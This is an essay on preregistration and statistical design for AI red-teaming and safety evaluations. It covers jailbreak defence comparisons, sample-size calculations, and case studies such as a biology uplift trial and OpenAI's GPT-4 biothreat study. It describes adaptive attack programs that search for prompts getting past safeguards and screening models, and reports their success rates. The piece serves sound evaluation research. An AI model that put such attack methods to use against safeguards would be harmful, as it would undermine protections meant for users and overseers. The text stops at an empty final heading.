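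One of Kaur's headline findings is that, for harms that are common enough, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single failure. With 520 prompts and the same rates of 1% and 0.5%, a clean result divides the odds of the higher rate by about 14, while a result with exactly one failure divides them by about 7. Both results favour the lower rate, as Kaur acknowledges in the body of the paper, because the two rates predict about five failures and about three. One failure still proves that the defence can be broken, and the comparison doesn't mean that a clean result can cancel it out.

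### When a hundred attempts are one trial

All these figures assume independent trials, and benchmark requests are often variations on a few templates. If the requests come in families of *m*, and results within a family have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of trials is roughly

*n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ].

If 520 requests come in families of 25, with a correlation of 0.1 within each family, they are equivalent to about 153 independent trials, and the upper bound rises from 0.57% to about 2%. This is an approximation, and Kaur recommends calculating the final interval with a statistical model that includes the clustering.

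Several answers to one prompt are not independent trials. Anthropic sampled five responses from Claude 2 to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts produced a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. That is about 1.2% of prompts. But users receive individual responses, and nobody outside Anthropic can calculate the rate for the 1,640 responses, because the report doesn't give the number of harmful ones. In a preliminary review of nine such disclosures by AI companies, Kaur found only one result with both an exact count of harmful cases and an exact total.

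Adaptive attacks reduce the number of trials further. If an expert sends a hundred messages and bases each one on the reply to the last, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial. To get a second trial, someone has to start again from the beginning, with a different person or random seed and nothing carried over. After one clean campaign, the 95% upper bound on the chance that another would succeed is 95%, and after five it is still 45%. (The 3/*n* shortcut works only for larger numbers.)

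One campaign can still be informative if the attacker succeeds much more often against weak defences than strong ones. In Kaur's illustration, an attacker breaks an unsafe target 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time. If she fails, the odds that the target is unsafe drop to a ninth of what they were. An attacker who breaks unsafe targets 90% of the time and acceptable ones 85% of the time has a higher success rate overall, but her failure lowers the odds by only a third. If a poor attacker with rates of 10% and 5% fails, we learn almost nothing, because the odds fall by only about 5%.

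Researchers can estimate the attacker's success rate on unsafe targets by testing the attacker on a positive control, a target they already know to be vulnerable. Kaur says laboratories routinely build such targets but almost never report how often their attacks succeed on them. For a jailbreak defence, the obvious control is the same model with the defence switched off. If the attack fails there too, its failure against the defence is not evidence that the defence works.

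### Registering the rules for adapting

Most of the conflict between planning and adapting goes away if the researcher registers rules for adapting and leaves the attacks open. In Gelman and Loken's terms, the attack prompts can depend on how the defence responds, as long as φ, the researcher's set of choices, doesn't depend on how the comparison is turning out. For example, the attacker can drop a disguise that keeps failing, but the researcher can't double the number of tries because her own defence is behind in the comparison.

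Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested seven safeguards with an adaptive attack whose whole procedure a researcher could have written down before running it. A search program put stock sentences in front of a harmful request and kept the combinations that brought the model closest to complying. It ran for 30 rounds with 24 candidate prompts in each. In every round, the program excluded any prompts the safeguard blocked, and if the safeguard changed the model's output, the program worked from the changed output. It therefore produced different prompts for each safeguard.

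However, a fixed procedure measures resistance only to that procedure. One safeguard in their study, a separate model that screens prompts and answers, reduced the program's success rate from 74% to 3%. They then tried a language model that rewrites its own attack prompts. It succeeded 19% of the time against the same safeguard, with a thirtieth of the search budget. A study that had registered only the first attacker would have made this safeguard look much stronger than it was, so a plan should include at least two attackers that work in different ways.

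Medical researchers have faced a related problem for longer. In 2025 the FDA, the US drug regulator, published a draft international guideline, *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials*, on trials that change in response to their own data, for example by dropping the less promising of two doses. Before such a trial begins, its sponsor has to specify when the interim analyses will happen, what may change, the rule expected to govern the change, the estimand (the treatment effect to be estimated) and the main analysis. If investigators adjust the number of patients after seeing the estimated effect and then analyse the data in the ordinary way, the rate of false positives can more than double.

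A red-teamer who wants to test her results halfway through and again at the end needs to correct for testing twice. She could use the 2.5% level each time, which keeps the overall risk of a false positive at or below 5%. She would also have to keep the interim result from the attack team, who might otherwise try harder against whichever defence was performing better.

The FDA's draft advises sponsors to keep adaptations in a confirmatory trial few and simple, and to settle open questions in exploratory trials first. For a red-teaming study, this means developing the attack freely on one set of goals and testing it on another. Before the test, the researcher files the finished attack program as a dated addition to her plan.

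*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligoric and Shah, 2026) suggests another way to separate the two stages. Researchers who use language models to generate or label data can keep adjusting the prompt until they get the result they want. Under the paper's protocol, a researcher perfects her method on current models, registers it along with a list of eligible future models, and runs it on the first of these released afterwards, so she can't have tuned it to that model.

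Registering the attack itself in advance would work well for the claim that one jailbreak beats another. It would work poorly for claims about a defence, because the attacker would have to finish before the defence appeared and so couldn't adapt to it. A researcher could instead register the procedure for developing the attack, including the hours and computing power allowed, and apply it afresh to the new model.

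### Vaccaro's template, field by field

Vaccaro designed a preregistration template for behavioural experiments on AI agents, where the researcher normally writes every prompt. The middle column of the table lists the items in the template, and the last column lists what a test of a defence would also need.

| Field | What the template asks for | For a test of a defence |
|---|---|---|
| Models and settings | Exact version, temperature and similar settings, random seeds, and limits on length, time and retries. For online models, the access date. For downloaded ones, the file's hash and any compression | The same details for the defence, the judge and any model that writes attacks |
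| Prompts | Every system message, instruction and example, word for word, and the source of any documents the model retrieves | The attacker's instructions, tools and starting prompts, with a log of the prompts it goes on to write |
| Pilot work | How many prompt versions the researcher tried, on which models, and whether the results shaped her hypotheses | Hours and queries spent on each defence, and the goals used |
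| Confirmatory and exploratory analyses | A label for each analysis. For confirmatory ones, the main outcome, the statistical test and the decision rule | The number of tries behind the success rate |
| Judge and exclusions | The judge's version and prompt, what happens if judges disagree or refuse, and how to treat unreadable, refused or filtered answers | The standard for a harmful answer, and who checks the judge |
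| Robustness checks | Every model, prompt and setting the researcher will vary, how she will combine the results, and a promise to report them all | Every attacker, including any that fails |
| Staged designs | Decision rules for later stages | When development ends, and what would extend it |
| Sharing | Whether and where she will publish raw answers, data and code | Who may see working jailbreaks |
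| Attestation | A statement that data collection has not begun | A statement that nobody has attacked the test goals |

The prompts field is the only one that an adaptive attack makes impossible to complete in full. The field for staged designs solves most of this problem. In Vaccaro's example, a researcher commits to giving the model 500 more tokens of context if its accuracy in the pilot is below 20%, and to using harder questions if it is above 90%. A red-teamer can write the same kind of rule for an attack that proves too weak.

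The record of pilot work is meant to stop a researcher from trying many versions of her experiment, registering the one that worked, and presenting the repeat as a confirmatory test. Vaccaro doesn't regard fifteen rounds of prompt-writing as misconduct, but readers should know about them, since the researcher may have chosen the final prompt because it gave the expected result. In red teaming, testing on new goals removes most of this bias, but the record is still needed to show how hard the team tried. If the team spent 200 hours attacking one defence and ten attacking the other, attacks on the second may succeed less often only because the team spent less time on them.

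A dishonest researcher can still leave pilots out or sign a false attestation. Vaccaro replies that a dated record makes lying riskier and easier to detect, especially if the researcher also shares the raw outputs. In a red-teaming study, a locked set of test goals offers better protection.

The template also asks researchers to say where they will keep their data, and Vaccaro encourages those who use online models to archive every input and output, because a company can change how a model behaves without renaming it. If a researcher attacks one defence in March and another in April, such a change could look like a difference between the defences, so she should alternate between them.

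### A plan for comparing two defences

Suppose a company is choosing between two ways to protect the same model. Defence A is a filter that screens requests and answers, and defence B is extra training that teaches the model to refuse. The company hires an independent researcher, who registers the plan below before her team starts work on the attacks. The numbers in the plan are examples, except for the 199 goals per defence, which come from a calculation below.

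| Item | Registered rule |
|---|---|
| Question | For a harmful goal from the stated pool, how likely is the attacker to get a harmful answer within 100 tries, and does this differ between A and B? |
| Defences | Exact versions, which the company may not change after the registration date |
| Goals | 398 goals on four named subjects, with no near-duplicates, split at random into 199 for each defence, and 60 more for development. A colleague outside the attack team holds the test goals and publishes a hash of the list |
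| Attacker's access | A full description of both defences. The attacker can send any text and sees every answer and every block, but can't see the model's weights |
| Development | 80 hours of work and 20,000 queries for each defence, on development goals only, with no restriction on method |
| Rule for a weak attack | If the attack breaks fewer than half of the development goals with no defence in place, the team spends 40 more hours on each defence. If it still breaks fewer than half, the researcher cancels the test |
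| Effort in the test | Two attack programs of different kinds, with 50 tries each per goal. They can change approach after every answer but carry nothing over to the next goal |
| Judge | Each program submits its two best answers for each goal. Two people who don't know which defence was in place label them by a written standard, and a third settles disagreements |
| Aggregation | A goal counts as broken if any submitted answer is harmful, and each goal counts once |
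| Stopping rule | Work on a goal ends after 100 tries, and the study ends after 398 goals. Nobody compares the defences before then |
| Primary outcome | The difference between A and B in the share of goals broken, with a 95% confidence interval and a two-sided test at the 5% level |
| Secondary outcomes | The success rate of each program separately, and the share of 400 harmless requests that each defence blocks |
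| Missing answers | Retry once, then count as a failed try |
| Deviations | A dated log with reasons. The report shows the registered analysis next to any changed one |

The attack programs can use any automated judge to guide their search, but people decide whether a goal counts as broken. Mistakes by the automated judge therefore weaken the attack but can't make a harmless answer count as a success. People read at most four answers per goal, or 1,592 in all, of the almost 40,000 the programs may produce.

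Without harmless requests in the test, a defence could win by blocking everything. Overblocking is a real risk for heavily defended models. When Alotaibi and Ahmed combined their seven safeguards, the combination wrongly refused 83% of harmless prompts, compared with the 60% they had estimated from measuring each safeguard separately.

If the test shows no significant difference, the researcher reports the observed difference and its interval but doesn't claim that the defences are equally good. If the difference is significant, she claims only that one defence did better against these two programs at this level of effort. After the planned test, anyone on the team can attack either defence without limits. She reports each break that one person has confirmed and another has reproduced, but doesn't count these breaks in the success rates.

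Some surprises would require a change of plan. If someone publishes a powerful new jailbreak halfway through the test, the researcher finishes the planned runs first, then tries the new jailbreak on both defences as an exploratory analysis. If the company withdraws the model, she reports the goals completed so far, which will be split about equally between the defences because she alternated between them. Gringras's log of departures is a good example of how to record such changes. Distinguishing planned changes from unplanned ones is essential, according to *The Adaptive designs CONSORT Extension (ACE) statement*, a reporting guideline for adaptive medical trials. It is a planned change when an attack program switches disguises after a refusal, but an unplanned one when the researcher replaces the program.

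### Why 199 goals for each defence

The number of goals depends on the smallest difference that the company cares about. Suppose that it wants to be able to tell a success rate of 20% from one of 10%, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. With *p*₁ and *p*₂ for the two rates and *p̄* for their average, the standard formula for the number of goals in each group is

*n* = [ 1.96 √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) ]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

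The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. *p̄* is 0.15, so the first square root is √0.255, or 0.505, and the second is √0.25, or 0.5. The sum in the brackets is 0.990 + 0.421 = 1.411, and its square is 1.99. Dividing by 0.1², or 0.01, gives 199.

More tries per goal wouldn't reduce the 199 goals needed in each group. The test will involve almost 20,000 queries for each defence, but those queries cover only 199 independent goals. If the goals came in families of ten with a correlation of 0.1 within each family, the researcher would need about 380 per group. HarmBench's 400 requests are just enough for two groups of 199, provided every request is independent and suitable. JailbreakBench, with 100 harmful requests, would be much too small. Even if the researcher found another 100 for the second defence, she would detect the difference only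 about half the time.

Detecting smaller differences takes far more goals. Telling 20% from 15% would take about 906 per group, and Kaur calculates that telling 1% from 0.5% takes 4,670. A study with 199 goals per group has enough to detect a ten-point difference but too few to measure it precisely. If the defences scored exactly 20% and 10%, the confidence interval for the difference would run from about 3 to 17 points.

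The researcher could save effort by using the same goals for both defences. Some goals are harder than others whatever the defence, and a paired comparison removes that source of noise. If results for the two defences had a correlation of 0.5, she would need only about 108 goals, each attacked once under each defence. That correlation is probably optimistic, because when Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the same attack twice on a model with no safeguards, the results for individual goals had a correlation of only 0.62, and the correlation between two different defences should be lower. With no correlation, she would need about 202 goals, still fewer than the 398 she would have to write if each defence had its own. Pairing suits attack programs that start afresh each time. Human attackers would remember what they had learned about a goal under the other defence, so separate groups are safer for them.

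If the company might use both defences at once, the plan needs a third group of goals to attack with both switched on. Multiplying the two separate success rates would give the correct combined rate only if the defences failed independently and the attacker didn't adjust to the combination. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's study, wherever the data were precise enough to compare, the attacker did better against the combined defences than the separate measurements predicted.

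## What happened when AI researchers preregistered their studies?

Machine-learning researchers have experimented with preregistration since at least 2019, mostly on ordinary problems such as recognising objects in images. AI safety researchers have preregistered some experiments with human participants, which resemble medical trials, but almost no studies of jailbreaks and defences.

### Two workshops at NeurIPS

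In December 2020, a workshop at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, accepted papers from researchers who had not yet run their experiments. It followed a small trial in computer vision. *The pre-registration experiment* (Bertinetto, Henriques and colleagues, 2020) explained that the field rewards researchers for beating the best score on a public benchmark, and that failures often go unpublished, so other groups waste time repeating them. NeurIPS hosted a second workshop in December 2021 after a number of people asked for one (Albanie, Henriques and colleagues, *The pre-registration workshop*).

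The organisers called their format preregistration, but psychologists would call it a registered report. *Pre-registration in a nutshell* (2021) sets out the 2021 rules. Authors submitted a proposal of up to five pages with no results, and reviewers had a week to judge it. Successful authors heard on 22 October and had until early May to submit the finished paper. In the second round, reviewers mainly checked that the authors had made a good-faith attempt to run the proposed experiments.

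Most of the 2020 authors whose progress is on record finished their studies. PMLR's *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning* contains 23 completed papers, including seven of the eight proposals that authors had presented as short talks. The missing one was about antagonistic agents in Markov games. In 2021, the organisers accepted ten proposals. The *NIPS Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning* entry in dblp, a computer science bibliography, lists volumes for those two years and none since.

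It is harder to establish how often the results matched the predictions. The 2021 workshop opened with a talk that, according to NeurIPS's *Opening remarks* (2021), summarised the positive and negative results of earlier papers, but nobody appears to have published a count. Machine learning therefore has no equivalent of psychology's comparison between registered reports and ordinary papers. Safety was a minor theme. Two of the 23 papers from 2020 were about robustness, and one of those tested a simulated cerebellum against adversarial inputs, which are designed to make a model fail.

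Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, point to one likely reason why registered reports did not spread. They need teams of qualified reviewers to assess every plan, whereas a researcher can file an ordinary preregistration without any. The timetable was probably another reason. An author who submitted a proposal in September 2021 might have to wait until the following May to submit the results, while a competitor could run the experiments at once and send a complete paper to another conference.

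### A lighter form for predictive models

Hofman and colleagues proposed a dated, two-part form that needs no reviewers. Before training a model, a researcher fills in the first part with her question, the outcome she wants to predict, the data, the measure of success, and the methods she will compare with her own. She can check the data for gaps and errors beforehand, but not for relationships between the inputs and the outcome. After choosing and tuning her model, but before running the test, she fills in the second part, which records the final method, any changes to the first part, and whether she has already seen the test data.

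The first part restricts how researchers can define the problem, a choice that a locked test set leaves open. Hofman and colleagues give an example from earlier work on predicting how often people will repost a social media message. A model that predicts whether a message will get at least ten reposts can be almost 100% accurate, because very few messages get that many, while a model that predicts the number of reposts explains only about 35% of the variation. A researcher who tried both could publish the first as a success and never mention the second, even if she used the test data only once.

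Hofman and colleagues watched six PhD students try the form in 90-minute sessions. The students had to predict depression in American teenagers from a survey with 12 possible outcome measures. Several needed reminders to commit to their choices before training. One registered a plan to replace missing answers with the mean and kept to it even after deciding that the most common answer would be better.

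The researchers then asked the students what they would do if the test score was disappointing. Three of the six described steps that reused the test data, although they had just filled in a form meant to prevent this. Five saw benefits in the form, and a common complaint was the time it took. The sessions are evidence that the form is usable, but not that it makes published results more reliable, because there was no comparison group and the researchers were there to give reminders.

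### A biology trial with 153 novices

Trial methods are easier to apply when the question is whether AI helps people do something dangerous, because researchers can randomly decide who gets the AI. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) did this in a real laboratory for *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people around Boston with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. For eight weeks in summer 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The materials were low-risk, and no participant built a dangerous virus.

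Seventy-six participants could use the internet but not AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. Nobody taught either group how to do the tasks, and participants had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The primary outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing a harmless virus.

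Hong and colleagues registered the trial before the participants began. They registered the full statistical plan after the trial had started but before the analysts knew who was in which group. An independent statistician assigned the groups with random numbers from a public source, using times that the team had registered in advance, so nobody could keep redrawing the groups to get a convenient result. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

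Four of the 77 participants with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not significant (p = 0.759). The secondary outcomes were the success rates on each of the four tasks after the introductory one, and none of those differed significantly either. Cell culture came closest, at 69% with AI and 55% without (p = 0.059).

The paper discloses several changes to the original plan, which the table compares with what the team did.

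| Item | Original plan | What the team did | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary outcome | Completing all three core tasks | The same | No change |
| Sample size | About 150 needed, 160 sought | 153 | Single intake |
| Main test | One-sided z-test | One-sided Fisher's exact test | Before unblinding |
| Virus yield needed for success | Original threshold | One-fifth of that threshold | After the trial, before unblinding |
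| DNA yield needed for partial success | 5 micrograms | 1 microgram | Before the first sample |
| Pipetting accuracy needed to move on | Within 5% | Within 10%, or ten days of trying | Day 2 |
| Combined estimate across tasks | None | A Bayesian model of all five tasks | After the main analysis |

Two of these changes could have affected the main result. The team replaced the z-test because its approximation breaks down when there are very few successes. The z-test would have given a p-value of about 0.64 on the final data, so the conclusion would have been the same.

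Lowering the virus threshold could only add successes. In the most extreme case, the original threshold would have disqualified all five successful participants without AI and none of the four with it. Fisher's test would then have given p = 0.06 and the original z-test p = 0.02, so the original test and threshold together would have shown a statistically significant benefit from AI. That case is very unlikely. The team also made both changes without knowing the groups, so it could not have chosen them to remove an unwelcome result. It said it lowered the threshold because it had given participants only small volumes of DNA to work with.

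Hong and colleagues overestimated how many people would succeed, which registration could not correct. They had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. The actual rates were so low that the 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the chance of success by three-quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

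### What the team found afterwards

Because so few participants finished, Hong and colleagues looked for signs of partial progress. Their Bayesian model combined the results of all five tasks and estimated that AI would multiply success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and found that the AI group was ahead on 21. They concluded in the abstract that AI did not substantially increase completion but was associated with "a modest performance benefit".

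The second half of that conclusion depends heavily on unregistered analyses. The AI group's lead on 21 steps is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already passed the first four. The registered measure of partial progress favored the AI group less consistently. On that measure, the group was slightly behind on virus production, although the later breakdown showed it ahead at every step of that task. The pooled estimate is a reasonable guide to what a larger trial should test, and Hong and colleagues label it as post hoc.

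The distinction is less clear in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers by Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial. The summary gives the completion rates of 5% and 7%, followed by a best estimate of AI's effect of between 0.69 and 2.4 times. That range matches the post hoc model's interval for the core tasks, while the interval for the registered comparison extends down to 0.24. A reader could easily mistake the narrower range for the registered result. The summary also counts 17 steps where the paper counts 22, with the AI group ahead on all but one in both versions.

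Without a registered primary outcome, the team could have written a much more alarming paper about cell culture alone, reporting that AI gives novices a significant advantage in the laboratory. Among participants who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 80% of those with AI succeeded at cell culture, compared with 62.5% of those without (p = 0.025). In the full sample, the AI group also succeeded at that task about six days sooner (p = 0.02). The heart trials that found benefits only on secondary outcomes were in the same position. Because this team had registered completion of the whole sequence as its primary outcome, cell culture was one result among several, and the main finding remained that AI had not significantly improved completion.

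### OpenAI's study of GPT-4 and biological threats

An earlier study shows what can happen when people can dispute how important each comparison is. In January 2024, Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI published *Building an Early Warning System for LLM-aided Biological Threat Creation*. They gave 50 biology experts and 50 students written tasks about the stages of creating a biological threat. Half of each group could use only the internet, and the other half could also use GPT-4. Experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a ten-point scale than experts without it, and students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher than students without it. OpenAI described this as at most a mild benefit and said the differences were not statistically significant.

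That verdict depended on a correction for multiple comparisons. OpenAI had measured accuracy, completeness, innovation, time taken and difficulty, so some differences could be expected to look significant by chance. The Bonferroni correction accounts for this by dividing the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. But OpenAI acknowledged in a note that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had assessed only that outcome. Critics, including the psychologist Gary Marcus, argued that the correction was too strict for a study meant to give early warning of a danger.

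Both positions are defensible. Someone who picks accuracy because it shows the largest effect is following a forking path, and the correction guards against that. But the correction also makes real effects harder to find, and the study was small. With 25 people in each group, a researcher has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations at the ordinary 5% threshold. If she corrects for ten comparisons, such as five measures in two groups of participants, she needs a difference of about 1.0 standard deviation to have the same chance.

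A decision rule filed in advance would have settled which analysis counted. OpenAI could have named total accuracy among experts as the primary outcome and tested it at 5% with no correction, or given all the measures equal weight and used the stricter, corrected threshold. Under the first rule, a significant result would have counted without argument, and under the second, nobody could have accused the company of choosing the correction because it made GPT-4 look safer. The rule would not have settled how large an increase in accuracy is dangerous, or made the groups larger.

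Hong and colleagues decided beforehand to name one primary outcome and not to correct the secondary ones for multiple comparisons, because each measured a separate skill. The choice made no difference in the full sample, where no secondary result reached the 5% threshold. It did matter among regular attenders, where the cell culture result passes at 5% but not at the 1.25% that a Bonferroni correction for four tasks would require.

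In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) side mostly with the critics of strict correction. They argue that this kind of study should reverse the usual priorities of behavioural science, because missing a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm. They recommend reporting both corrected and uncorrected p-values, and they call preregistration essential because the results can influence whether a company releases a model. They criticise existing studies by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta for problems such as small samples and missing control groups.

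They want studies to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would raise a safety concern, and give a fivefold increase in performance as an example. By that standard, the biology trial was large enough. If 6.6% of novices succeed without AI, groups of about 76 give a better than 95% chance of detecting a fivefold increase, and the trial's confidence interval excludes an increase that large. If a doubling would raise a concern, the same trial was far too small. Whether its result is reassuring therefore depends on the smallest effect that would raise a concern, which researchers should choose before they see the data.

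When a result isn't significant, Vaccaro and colleagues recommend an equivalence test with limits fixed in advance. Neither biology study can support a claim that AI made no difference. In the laboratory trial, for example, the confidence interval includes both a large benefit and a large handicap.

### Registered studies of models themselves

Researchers who test models without human participants rarely register their plans. Gringras writes that preregistration is "virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation". This is his impression, and nobody appears to have published a count like the one for sports science.

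His scaffolding study is one of the few clear exceptions, though not all of it was registered. He registered the main study and a follow-up, but designed the experiment on question format only after the main results suggested that format might explain the harm from one scaffold. He fixed that experiment's design before collecting the data but did not register it, and he labels it exploratory throughout. It would be a good candidate for a registered repeat because it produced one of the paper's most striking findings.

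Preregistered tests of jailbreaks or defences are even rarer, as are preregistered studies of deception or misalignment in models. No well-known attack success rate appears to come from a study that publicly preregistered its attacker, budget, judge and stopping rule. Neither Gringras's study nor the biology trial is an exception, because Gringras did not test jailbreaks or defences and the trial measured what people could do with AI.

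Both studies borrowed from clinical trials. Gringras, who has a medical degree, adopted equivalence tests and blinded scoring, and Hong and colleagues followed the reporting and statistical guidelines for such trials. Most people who write jailbreak papers come from computer science, where reviewers seldom ask for a registered plan.

Company red teams may write internal plans, but outsiders usually can't check them. Vaccaro and colleagues note that many of these exercises are done in private and end in a short summary with little detail about the method. An internal plan can still help staff stick to the method they chose, but readers can't tell whether the company originally planned to report a different outcome from the published success rate, or whether the team changed the judge halfway through.

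## Should preregistration be required for safety claims?

Vaccaro wants preregistration to become standard practice for behavioural experiments on AI agents, and asks conferences, journals and funders to encourage or require it. She argues that researchers should commit to their choices before collecting data because they can choose from a huge number of specifications, trying another takes almost no effort, and the attempts they drop leave no visible trace. She was not writing about red teaming, and these premises fit some kinds of red teaming better than others.

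### Many choices, cheap trials and no trace

The premise about choices fits red teaming well. Vaccaro points out that settings such as prompt wording are easy to vary, affect the results and have no principled default. Red-teamers have a few defaults, such as HarmBench's requests and classifier, but can ignore them. Changing only the judge can move an attack from the bottom of a ranking to the top.

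She compares how easily researchers can rerun three kinds of study. Experiments on people leave many choices open, but recruitment, payment and ethics review make each extra version expensive. Ordinary machine-learning benchmarks are easy to rerun, but fixed test sets and standard metrics limit the choices. Experiments on AI agents are easy to rerun and also leave many choices open. Automated jailbreak studies fall into this third group, but a human red team that spends 80 hours on each defence can't repeat the exercise forty times and keep the best result.

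The argument for preregistration also applies when trials are slow or expensive. A team that has spent months collecting answers can still rescore them with another judge in an afternoon. Medical researchers adopted registration for clinical trials, which are among the most expensive experiments.

The third premise is only partly true of red teaming. In Vaccaro's example, a paper reports results from GPT-4 and never mentions that the researcher also tested Claude and Gemini. Readers can't see those other tests, but the companies that ran the models may have logs of them, and the researcher has the bills for them. If such records exist, the researcher could publish them afterwards, and readers would learn from them much of what they would learn from a plan filed in advance.

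### Does the commitment have to come first?

Lakens, a psychologist who writes about research methods, says that preregistration is meant to prevent bias from selectively reported analyses, in a way that others can check (Lakens, 2019). He limits it to questions about estimating a population value from a sample, which he contrasts with developing theories. An attack success rate is an estimate of this kind, but a search for new kinds of failure is not. *New paper* (Lakens et al., 2024) again defends a narrow use of preregistration, as a way for others to judge how severe a test was.

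The philosopher Deborah Mayo developed this idea of severity. A claim passes a severe test if the method would very probably have given a less favourable result had the claim been false. In *Preregistration has a socio-epistemological and a logical rationale* (2026), Mayo agrees that searching through data usually makes a test less severe, but describes cases where it does no harm. For example, police may search a whole DNA database for a match without having named a suspect in advance. If the database holds a million profiles and the test wrongly matches one person in ten billion, the chance of any false match is still only about 1 in 10,000.

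A red-teamer can prove that a model has a weakness no matter how many prompts failed first, as long as an expert has checked the model's answer. A long search that relies on an automated judge is a much less severe test, because the judge's false alarms accumulate.

Some statisticians think the researcher's plan has no bearing on the strength of the evidence. On their view, 138 clean trials mean the same whether the researcher planned to run exactly 138 or stopped there because she was satisfied. The likelihood ratios that Kaur uses for clean results are also the same in both cases. Mayo objects that flexible stopping raises the chance of reaching a wrong conclusion, even if the calculated strength of the evidence doesn't change. But both sides need all the data. If a company runs five red-teaming campaigns and reports only the clean one, its likelihood ratio is wrong too, because it omits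 four results. The dispute therefore weakens the case for fixing the sample size in advance more than the case for a complete record.

### When an experiment costs a dollar

The best-known objection to preregistering AI experiments comes from Horton's *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023). Horton used GPT-3 in place of human subjects, asking it, for example, whether a shop may fairly raise the price of snow shovels after a storm. He argued that registries work because experiments have a fixed cost, and that when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be" of registering it. He preferred a norm of "push button" reproducibility, letting anyone copy the code, rerun the experiment and see whether small changes in framing affected the result.

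At Horton's prices, running all 108 specifications of the stage-play study one after another would cost $108 and take 54 minutes. Vaccaro replies that this is why preregistration is needed, because it restrains researchers now that cost no longer does. She draws a comparison with meta-analysis, where researchers can reanalyse published studies endlessly and nearly for free, yet PROSPERO, a registry for such reviews, is now widely endorsed.

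The comparison shows that registration can become normal where studies are easy to rerun, though wide endorsement isn't evidence that it reduces bias there. It also doesn't fully answer Horton's point about incentives, because someone who can finish a study in an hour can run it first and register it afterwards without the registry showing this. Red-teamers can prevent this by having a colleague withhold the test goals until the plan is registered, or by registering a test of a model that doesn't exist yet.

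Horton also had a different purpose. He wanted simulations to suggest ideas that researchers would then test on people, and those tests would eventually catch a false lead. A jailbreak success rate usually gets no such follow-up, because developers and buyers use it directly. A later version of his paper takes the danger more seriously and warns that researchers can try prompt after prompt and report only the favourable results. It recommends publishing the code and repeating each experiment under many variations, such as translating the prompt into another language and back. Those repeats amount to a small multiverse analysis, but the researcher still chooses which variations to include.

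### Secret pilots, surprises and arbitrary choices

*A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux, 2023) presents the arguments as a dialogue between two invented philosophers. The one who is sceptical of preregistration imagines Hippocrates studying wounded soldiers to test two ideas, that compassion resides in the heart and that reason resides in the brain. Hippocrates looks at the soldiers, sees that only the second idea holds up, and then registers and "confirms" only that one, so his registration hides the failure of the first.

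The defender's remedy is to register before collecting any data. In a drug trial, the deadline is clearly before the first patient is assigned to a treatment. But most language research reuses existing datasets, and the sceptic replies that the rule would allow only one preregistered study per dataset. The defender sees that as an advantage if it pushes researchers to create new test data. Jailbreak studies fall between these cases, because a model's answers to HarmBench are new data each time, but an experienced red-teamer already knows which requests tend to succeed. Vaccaro's template asks researchers to declare any pilots they have run, which helps with honest researchers and makes it riskier for others to hide them.

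She also objects that published code leaves out the paths a researcher dropped, which puts the work of finding them on the wrong people. Reviewers have deadlines and other researchers would have to pay for the extra queries, while the person who tried the alternatives already knows what they were.

Another worry is that registration would discourage surprise discoveries. Vaccaro answers that researchers may explore freely if they label the results as exploratory, and that a surprise is more credible if a registered follow-up confirms it. Søgaard and colleagues worry that if preregistered papers are easier to publish, supervisors will steer students towards safe, confirmatory projects even though no rule forbids exploratory ones. That would be a loss in red teaming, where an unexpected failure can matter more than a precise success rate. A conference could reduce this pressure by requiring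 plans only for papers that report rates or comparisons, and by judging newly found weaknesses on whether others can reproduce them.

Researchers also need an acceptable way to publish when a prediction fails. In another of the dialogue's examples, Ann and Bob both expect one training technique to beat a rival. Ann finds that the rival is better and publishes that, pretending she expected it. Bob keeps looking for datasets until he finds some on which his favourite wins. The sceptic thinks Ann has served the field better, and that letting researchers do what she did makes them less likely to behave like Bob. The defender answers that Ann could reclassify her finding as exploratory. Requiring preregistration without allowing this would encourage more researchers to search for favourable datasets, as Bob did.

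Critics also say that any single registered specification is arbitrary, since it is one of thousands. Vaccaro concedes this but answers that researchers can register a set of specifications, with a rule for combining the results. She also rejects the view that preregistration ties researchers to significance tests, since a plan can just as well specify an estimand, a measure of error or a decision threshold. That suits safety work, where it is often more important for a company to know whether a success rate is below some limit than whether two rates differ.

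### The objection from weak theory

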